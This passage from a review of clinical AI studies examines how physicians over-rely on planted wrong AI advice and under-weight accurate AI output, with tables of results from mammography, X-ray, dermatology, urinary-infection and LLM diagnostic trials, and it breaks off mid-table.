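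The 105 physicians in this experiment gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "high" but only 56% of those labeled "low". They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" patients, so the label affected their beliefs as well as their prescriptions. In a real clinic, it would have harmed people. The average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, and between six and seven of them did not recover but would have with the drug. In the "high" group, this happened to between one and two patients.

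The physicians' rating was almost exactly right for the "low" group, but they overrated the drug for the "high" group. Their own choices probably contributed to this error, because they left only about three "high" patients untreated on average and so learned very little about how such patients fared without the drug. Their rating of 69.5 for this group is close to the 70% recovery rate among the "high" patients they treated, as if they had credited the drug with every recovery. In the "low" group, they could compare treated and untreated patients. Clinicians who act on a false label may therefore not see the evidence that would refute it.

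In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, whatever their label, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The 118 physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones. A lack of untreated patients cannot explain the rating for "low" patients, because the average physician withheld the drug from about 19 of them and would have seen about 13 recover.

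Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients or the disease, and medical training teaches doctors to respect an established classification unless they have strong reason not to. This defence is stronger for the early patients than for ratings given after seeing 60 outcomes. A more serious limitation is that every patient had an AI label, so the experiments cannot separate the influence of AI from that of labels in general. In an earlier version of the task, members of the public made the same mistake with a classification that the researchers had not described as AI-based. The physicians' attitudes to AI, measured only in the first experiment, did not predict how closely they followed the labels in it.

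Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises a study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They were still right more often than not when the AI was always wrong, so they evidently didn't always follow it. But only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had deteriorated, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. In the final stage the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display, which may have confused the physicians independently of the AI's advice.

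### Real errors under time pressure

Errors that experimenters invent may differ from those that real models make. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working model in their tumour-cell experiment. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others, partly because those images came from different collections than its training data.

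Their 7% rate of negative consultations represents 38 of 560 assessments. An assessment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In another 29 assessments, the AI led an expert to replace a wrong answer with a right one. So when the experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right. Yet their estimates improved on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with AI. The count of consultations misses improvements that don't cross the 25% line, such as when an expert moves from 60% to 50% and the truth is 45%.

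For half of the images, a countdown gave the experts ten seconds. There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without. In these cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but chance could account for the difference because there were few cases and the errors varied widely in size. There is firmer evidence that average reliance on the AI across all images rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. Pathologists at work have many specimens to get through but no countdown for each one, so the effect in a laboratory could be larger or smaller.

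### Why the rates differ so widely

Much of the variation arises because researchers divide by different totals. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of knee scans in which Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to assess 200 cases of possible ligament injury. AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Errors due to automation bias made up 45.5% of the remaining errors but only about 1.6% of all assessments.

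| Experiment | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced mammogram readers (Dratsch and colleagues) | 80% graded wrongly | images with a wrong suggestion |
| Surgeons (STITCHES) | 61% accepted | wrong overlays |
| Radiologists reading X-rays (Gaube and colleagues) | 28% wrong both times | radiologists |
| Knee scans (Leivaditis and colleagues) | 45.5% due to automation bias | errors remaining with AI |
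| Knee scans, same data | 1.6% due to automation bias | all assessments |
| Tumour-cell estimates (Rosbach and colleagues) | 7% negative consultations | all assessments |

The share of planted errors also matters. Each error gives researchers a chance to observe deference, but too many would alert participants to the manipulation. For this reason, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on decisions in medical emergencies, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their suggestions wrong after the first ten. A breast clinic would be unlikely to keep using software with that error rate.

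A high error rate increases the total number of wrong decisions. If inexperienced radiologists fail to correct 80% of wrong suggestions, they will leave 240 wrong grades in every 1,000 mammograms when the software errs 30% of the time, but only 16 when it errs 2% of the time. However, readers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as they did in the letter-search experiments, so radiologists might miss more than 80% of a good system's mistakes. Planted-error studies therefore probably overstate how many bad decisions the software causes, but may understate how likely a clinician is to accept any given mistake.

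The difficulty of the task also matters. In the emergency experiment, the researchers placed the wrong recommendations on borderline decisions to make them believable, and such errors are hard for anyone to catch. A wrong label on an obvious fracture would have been accepted much less often. Familiarity with the task may matter too. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, the participants were mostly nurses and accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied rather little on the AI when classifying skin images, a routine task in their specialty.

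Clinicians would also make some of these mistakes without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this by having the software produce a diagnosis in every consultation but showing it to only some of the physicians. When the software was wrong, physicians who saw its diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who didn't see it. The effect of seeing the wrong diagnosis may therefore be nearer 17 percentage points than 57, and with so few consultations even that difference could be due to chance.

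Rosbach and colleagues asked the same people to judge first. This serves a similar purpose and gives lower rates, because it counts only the correct answers that people give up. But committing to an answer immediately before seeing the AI's may itself change how people behave. Trials of remedies can test whether it makes them more careful.

Nobody in these experiments could hurt a patient. Gaube and colleagues note that an online test poorly captures the risk of a real decision, and that physicians may have looked less carefully as a result. Rosbach and colleagues raise the same limitation about their images, which lacked clinical background. But people who know they are being studied may also try harder than they would at the end of a shift. Khera and colleagues argued in an editorial on Jabbour's experiment that ordinary time pressure would probably make such errors worse. Nobody has measured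 which of these influences is stronger.

### From planted errors to practice

The design is good at establishing cause. The X-ray experiment randomly assigned participants right or wrong advice for each image, so neither harder images nor weaker doctors can explain why accuracy fell with wrong advice. The results from radiologists, surgeons, pathologists and general physicians are consistent enough to show that being qualified does not by itself ensure that clinicians will reliably filter out a system's mistakes.

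The size of the problem in practice depends on how often the software errs and how many of its errors someone else catches. The mammogram readers in the experiment worked alone, whereas in many European screening programmes two radiologists read each mammogram, and recalled patients have further tests before any treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that covers these experiments, classes simulated reading studies as a "signal" that can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is from relying on AI.

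Perhaps the biggest gap is the experiments' short duration. An experiment with 50 mammograms is weak evidence of how a radiologist behaves after two years with the same software. She may have learned that it makes mistakes on scars from earlier surgery and check those images with particular care, or she may have stopped checking. The physicians who treated 60 imaginary patients failed to recognize a false label even though they learned every outcome immediately, and screening radiologists get feedback far more slowly.

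## Experiments with wrong written advice and drafts

A label on a scan makes one claim, but an LLM can offer a diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and a list of next steps, any of which can be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians handle such advice. They ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in April 2026.

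### A trial with trained physicians

All 44 participants had medical degrees and had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six vignettes. They could use ordinary reference material and recommendations from GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to sound recommendations throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's official record, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

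*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

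Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice. Under the scoring scheme in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, correct findings for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

| Measure | Sound advice throughout | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
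|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't match a simple subtraction of the averages.

These figures probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they cover all six cases and only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point gap implies a loss of about 28 points on each altered case. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants did. If the others lost nothing, the loss among those who consulted it was nearer 40 points. Both assumptions could be wrong. For example, a physician who spotted one planted error may have ignored sound advice in a later case, and some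 of the loss would then be due to under-reliance.

The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training was not enough to prevent substantial harm from wrong advice. Everyone took the course, so, as Bihorac notes, the trial can't show how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, misreads the trial as showing that the training made no difference to automation bias.

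There was no group without AI either, so it is unclear whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better alone. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did have such a group. The 58 physicians who completed it had also trained in using LLMs. Those with access to an LLM scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. That 42.6% is well below the 73.3% scored with half-wrong advice in the later trial, and also below the estimate above of around 60% for the altered cases alone. These differences seem more likely to come from harder cases or stricter grading in the earlier trial than from a benefit of wrong advice, although a flawed recommendation can still contain useful suggestions for tests.

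Advice of mixed quality can still help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, LLM-suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians, but not specialists, identify rare blood diseases. Biased responses greatly reduced the gain.

### Deference to machines or to advice in general

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague also harms a doctor's reasoning. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed AI advice with sound AI advice, so the gap they found could come from bad advice of any source. The objection is right about the design. The trial shows that physicians deferred to an AI's wrong answers, but not that they did so because the answers came from an AI.

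Testing whether physicians are especially biased toward machines would take four groups. Two would receive the sound text and two the flawed text. Within each pair the wording would be identical, but one group would believe that an AI wrote it and the other that a specialist did. If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points in both cases, there would be no special bias toward machines. If it lowered them by 14 points when physicians believed an AI wrote it and by 6 when they believed a specialist did, the belief that an AI wrote it would account for 8 of the 14 points. To measure that 8-point difference as precisely as Qazi and colleagues measured their 14-point one, the trial would need about 176 physicians, roughly four times as many as they had.

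The existing evidence favours the objection. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted written recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human. Even with similar adoption overall, they could still accept wrong advice more readily from one source than from the other.

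If the woman with myasthenia gravis is diagnosed with ALS, she may go without a treatment that works, whether an LLM or a colleague first suggested the diagnosis. A hospital that relies on physicians to catch an LLM's errors needs to know how many they miss, even if they also miss errors made by colleagues. An LLM's error can also recur in every hospital that uses the model, whereas a specialist's misconception affects only the patients she advises on.

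The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If physicians overestimate machines in particular, teaching them how LLMs fail should help. If they tend to accept any plausible advice, having them commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice may work better. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested nudges, a different kind of remedy.

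### When the physician and the AI disagree

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw an LLM's choice and passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the LLM's choice, then kept or changed their own answer. Comparing their first and final answers shows whether the advice corrected or misled them.

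Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table divides the 736 decisions by who was right at the start. Some counts were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| Physician's first answer | LLM's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

In 23 negative consultations, 3% of all decisions, physicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In six of these the LLM had agreed with the correct answer, so the changes were presumably slips or second thoughts. The other 17 made up 35% of the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the LLM was wrong. Physicians also rejected 61 correct LLM answers that would have corrected their own mistakes. The LLM was right 87.5% of the time, so physicians would have scored higher by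 always copying it. When the physician and the LLM were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on reconsidering.

Physicians' responses to the LLM's advice varied with whether they thought its cited passages supported it. When the LLM was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the passages supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. When the LLM was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer 77% of the time if they saw support for it and 34% if they did not.

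It is less clear that the citations caused the reversals. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad passages at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the LLM's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have found the passage more convincing for that reason. The groups are also small. Still, in 15 cases physicians gave up a correct answer while believing that the evidence supported a wrong one, which no passage could have established. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer without addressing the question.

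### Drafted replies to patients

Many patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website or app, and some hospitals have an LLM draft the replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

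- a misspelt medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. Only one physician corrected all four, which is about as many as chance would produce. Physicians caught a third of the errors on average, and someone with a one-in-three chance of catching each error would catch all four only once in 81 attempts.

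For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without any edits. At least 13 left each error in place, so at least four edited each faulty draft and still missed the error. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a physician has checked the content. In pilots with real patients, drafts almost always needed editing, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. But a hospital can't determine from the number of edits how many errors its physicians caught.

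Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% that they were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate. The drafts were mostly sound, so some of this approval was reasonable. But a hospital that surveyed these physicians about the safety of its drafting tool would have received a misleadingly favourable answer.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the run of good drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance. That is possible, although 18 messages in one session leave little time for complacency to develop. A larger problem is that nobody answered the same messages without a draft. Some physicians might have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing from scratch, so the number of errors that survived review doesn't show how many the drafts caused.

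### Lower trust and continued acceptance

Asking clinicians how much they trust each piece of advice, instead of the tool as a whole, might give a better warning. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the pilot study mentioned in section 3, tested whether such ratings match behaviour. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases with a written diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. They then learned whether the recommendation had been correct. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong.

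After adjustment for other factors, participants' trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, so they were responding to something in the text before anyone told them the answer. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw (374 of 748).

People can trust wrong advice less and still accept it. Participants accepted about 84% of the correct recommendations and a smaller share of the wrong ones, so acceptance fell along with trust, but not far enough. Someone willing to act on any advice she rates 4 or above will still accept advice that has dropped from 6 to 5. The averages may also combine obvious errors, which almost everyone distrusted and rejected, with convincing ones that people trusted and accepted. The researchers say their results do not establish that anyone recognised an error and accepted it anyway.

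Feedback did not visibly make people more cautious. The first wrong recommendation followed four correct ones, and 28 of 68 participants (41%) accepted it. The acceptance rate across all the wrong recommendations was higher, at 50%, but the later cases may have been harder to judge.

The participants' decisions were right about 66% of the time, well above the 48% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. If they accepted the same shares of correct and wrong recommendations (84% and 50%) from a tool that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 80%, ten points below the tool's own. The pilot is clearly limited as evidence about clinics because the participants came from a paid online panel, the researchers did not verify their credentials, and most were nurses judging diagnoses that a physician would make in many workplaces.

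### Why prose is harder to check than a label

A physician checking a page of text has many claims to test, while a radiologist checking a label has only one and usually knows the alternatives. If a draft makes 12 factual statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 11% of drafts will contain at least one error. The sentences around the error are correct, so the reviewer has little reason to slow down when she reaches it. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical text from GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

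Some of these claims are easy to check if the reviewer thinks to do so. The muscle test in the ALS recommendation did not appear in the case, so comparing the two would have exposed it. Other claims take much more work. Ashoo divides checking an AI answer into three steps: confirming that the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, that the answer interprets them properly, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. A physician can do the first by following a link, but the third may require her to work through the whole problem, because an answer can cite every study accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

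Omissions are, in principle, even harder to catch. The advice about stomach viruses in the ketoacidosis draft might have been good for another child. To see what was wrong, the physician had to read the parent's message, ask what dangerous condition could explain it, decide what an adequate reply must include, and notice that the draft lacked it. People in the letter-search experiments struggled to find a missed T even though, unlike the physician, they knew what they were looking for. Reading the draft first makes the physician's task harder, because she sees a plausible explanation before she has thought of any others.

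The portal simulation was too small to confirm or refute this. Physicians missed the two failures to recognise an emergency about as often as the two factual errors, but with 20 participants and four drafts, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Physicians also missed errors that took no clinical reasoning to detect, such as the misspelt drug name.

Most of the work of writing a reply is deciding what it should contain, so a physician who does this properly for every message is mainly saved the typing by a draft. If she skips this step, she can still correct the tone or a clumsy phrase, and the message will look reviewed. Software can count rejected labels, but another clinician has to compare an edited message with the patient's original question to find out whether it is missing something important.

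## Experiments in which clinicians give AI too little weight

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians missed more correct answers by rejecting the LLM's good advice than by accepting its bad advice. In other experiments, the tendency to disregard good advice was even stronger.

### The same result from a dipstick or an AI tool

Doctors often have to treat a suspected urinary tract infection before it is confirmed, because a laboratory culture takes two to four days. In the meantime, they can dip a test strip in the urine. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used this decision to compare how physicians respond to AI and to a familiar test. They recruited 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics.

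Each physician read six vignettes of women with urinary symptoms, estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The physician then saw a positive or negative result and could revise both answers. The result came from a dipstick for 193 physicians, chosen at random, and from an imaginary AI tool that predicted the culture result from the patient's records and dipstick for the other 179. The researchers told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so the same result should have had the same effect on both groups.

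The dipstick moved physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, while the AI tool moved them by about 11 points, or 41% less. In the AI group, 34% of physicians effectively ignored the tool, changing their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the correct response. Suppose a physician starts with a 50% probability of infection, or 50 in 100 similar women. The test is positive in 40 of the 50 infected women and 20 of the 50 uninfected women, so the probability of infection after a positive result is 40 in 60, or 67%. The test is negative in the other 10 infected women and 30 uninfected women, so the probability after a negative result is 10 in 40, or 25%.

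The same calculation is shorter in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a result occurs in infected patients as in uninfected ones. It is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for a positive result and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a negative one. Odds of 1 to 1 therefore become 2 to 1 or 1 to 3. The negative result is stronger evidence because dividing the odds by three changes them more than doubling them does.

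Huang and colleagues estimated the power to which physicians, in effect, raised the likelihood ratio of a test result. The power is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and 0 for someone who ignores the result. It averaged 1.07 after a positive dipstick result and 1.12 after a negative one, compared with 0.87 and 0.55 for the AI tool. The table applies these averages to a physician whose initial estimate is 50%.

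| Result | Correct new probability | Typical response to dipstick | Typical response to AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Most of the shortfall is in the response to negative AI results. Even the physicians who used the AI tool underreacted to its negative results (0.77), though they overreacted somewhat to its positive ones (1.26). Huang and colleagues attribute this to training. Doctors learn that a negative dipstick helps rule out an infection, but they had no such rule for an unfamiliar AI tool, even when told its sensitivity and specificity.

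Outside an experiment, a doctor may have good reason to doubt a developer's accuracy figures. Some discounting would also be rational if the AI based its prediction on facts she had already considered, such as the patient's age. But the vignettes contained little history, so the overlap was small, and neither reason explains why physicians discounted negative results so much more than positive ones.

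Physicians who ignored the tool were more likely to write that they distrusted it or could not see how it worked. They tended to work in clinics that held more telephone consultations, but were similar to their colleagues in age, gender and prescribing records. None of the physicians mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without holding individual clinicians responsible, so American physicians might answer differently.

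### Counting the same evidence twice

The weak response to negative results affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe an antibiotic dropped the plan in 40% of cases after a negative dipstick, and in only about 25% after a negative AI result. The patients were fictional and had no true diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show which prescriptions were mistaken. But physicians who respond less to reassuring results will prescribe more antibiotics for the same patients, which encourages resistant bacteria.

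The second part of the experiment tested correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Physicians read three more vignettes, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. The researchers told about half of the physicians that the AI had used the dipstick result in its prediction. For these physicians, the dipstick added no new information if the AI had used it properly. The researchers told the others that it had not, so they had two separate pieces of evidence and should have changed their estimates more. Both groups changed their estimates by about 21 points.

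Suppose the AI result and a dipstick test are both positive, with likelihood ratios of 2 and 1.4. A physician who starts at a probability of 50% should reach 67% if the AI has already used the dipstick result. If she counts the dipstick again, she multiplies the odds by 2.8 and reaches 74%.

Double counting also appeared to increase prescribing. In low-risk patients with the same symptoms, physicians prescribed antibiotics about 8.5% of the time after a positive AI result alone, and about 17% of the time when a redundant positive dipstick accompanied it. This comparison includes only 130 decisions, and the cases with both results always came later in the survey, so a general drift in prescribing may have contributed. Still, the experiment suggests that doctors can underweight an AI result on its own but overweight the same information when it appears twice.

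### Radiologists with a better algorithm

Radiologists and the software that assists them also have overlapping information, because both read the same scan. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2023) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists read some images alone, some with the AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

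The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When shown its predictions, the radiologists gave estimates about 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with AI when it put the probability of an abnormality close to zero, and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. They also did worse with AI when they had been confident on their own that nothing was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own judgement, and wrongly treated it as independent of that judgement although both were based on the same X-ray.

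In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists' own judgement had a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. AI evidence that would quadruple the odds of disease if it were independent raised them by only about 40%. Giving good evidence too little weight wastes some of its value but should not make decisions worse, whereas counting the same evidence twice can. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and correctly judges it harmless. Because of the same shadow, the AI gives the abnormality a probability of 40%, well above its usual rate. She takes this as new evidence of disease and raises her estimate, although she has already considered the shadow.

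Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the cases, with the AI deciding those where it is confident and a radiologist reading most of the others without its help. For one common finding, they calculate that radiologists would need to read only about half of the cases, even if missing an abnormality were extremely harmful. This result depends on how the radiologists in the experiment behaved. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment correctly, it would make sense to give many more cases to a radiologist with AI.

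Practice with feedback may make clinicians less likely to dismiss AI. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 lung-scan study by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, in which radiologists who received feedback over time rejected the AI's information less often but did not stop entirely.

### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that 223 dermatologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, relied very little on AI. They rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had picked five lesions at random for the AI to rate incorrectly.

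The dermatologists' accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, but copying the AI would have given them 79%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

The dermatologists kept a correct answer despite bad advice in 86% of cases, mainly because they seldom followed any advice. They gave up a correct answer in the other 14%, slightly more often than they accepted a needed correction (10%). The 86% therefore does not show that they were good at spotting bad advice.

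The scoring somewhat exaggerates how reluctant the dermatologists were to follow the AI. A rating near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist could move a long way towards the AI and still be marked wrong. But the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, compared with about 0.5 among the pathologists who estimated tumour cells, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less but gained about as much accuracy from it as their juniors did, roughly one percentage point.

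### AI alone against physicians with AI

If physicians disregard good advice, an AI may do better alone than with a physician in charge. Goh and colleagues raised this possibility in a 2024 trial in which 50 general physicians worked on six diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave o1-preview, an early version of an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering, the same cases and five more from an earlier trial about managing patients' care. The table gives median scores.

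| Who answered | Six diagnostic cases | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 34% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

On the diagnostic cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. On the management cases the difference was only one point, so involving a physician doesn't always lower the score. Inexperience with LLMs may explain part of the diagnostic gap, since access to an LLM raised scores much more in the later trial, where physicians had been trained to use LLMs. However, the cases and grading may not have been comparable.

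Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1 on 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital, using text from their medical records. Two senior physicians diagnosed the same patients from the same text, and two others graded the answers without knowing which came from AI. At triage, when the staff had the least information, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. At admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians.

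This is strong evidence that o1 was better than these physicians at diagnosing from written records. It doesn't show what would happen if physicians reviewed o1's answers, because none of them did. Comparing the 89% for o1-preview with the 41% for physicians with GPT-4 doesn't show this either, because GPT-4 is a much weaker model. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with more capable models, so the gap in diagnosis from records may now be wider. The effect of human review still needs to be tested directly.

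### The case against routine review

In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, in which combining people with AI improved results when the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also cite research showing that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, is strongest among highly trained experts.

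This follows from the break-even rule for overrides, which becomes harder to satisfy as the AI improves. The dermatologists' results show how much accuracy can be lost, since the dermatologists ended 14 points below the AI alone. Neal Khosla runs the healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. These financial interests are a reason for some caution about their forecasts.

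One objection is that researchers have tested AI mostly on selected cases. Written vignettes usually include the relevant facts and leave out the clutter of a real record, which makes the task easier for an LLM. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this problem for several of their tests, but their emergency cases were unselected and unedited. The objection is therefore weaker for diagnosis from hospital records than for most other tasks.

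Results also depend on which physicians researchers compare with the AI. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study in which an AI model diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than readers with less than three years of experience, about as accurately as those with three to ten years, and less accurately than dermatologists with more than ten. A hospital could benefit from having senior dermatologists review such a model's diagnoses but lose accuracy if trainees reviewed them.

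A stronger reply is that clinicians have information the AI lacks. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe or hear that she is in distress, and Brodeur and colleagues tested neither. In the X-ray experiment, statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' judgements would have been more accurate than using either alone, but the radiologists did not achieve this themselves. Their extra information is a good reason to involve them, but perhaps they should record what they know and let software combine it with the AI's prediction, instead of having the final say. Some of their advantage will disappear if developers give the AI the same patient history.

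Accountability is a different kind of reason for review. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can reasonably expect someone to answer for it, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than a doctor would. A hospital could meet that expectation without having a physician approve every output, by making a named clinician responsible for deciding which cases the AI handles, checking samples of its work and stopping it when results deteriorate. Hospitals could therefore drop routine review and keep substantial human oversight, though many would need changes in law and insurance first.

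### Why the experiments disagree

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, attribute many of the contradictions in this field to researchers comparing different tasks and users. Two experiments with skin specialists show how much the task can matter. In both, physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

| Experiment | Wrong at first, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | Right at first, AI wrong: gave up the right answer |
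|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, written questions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
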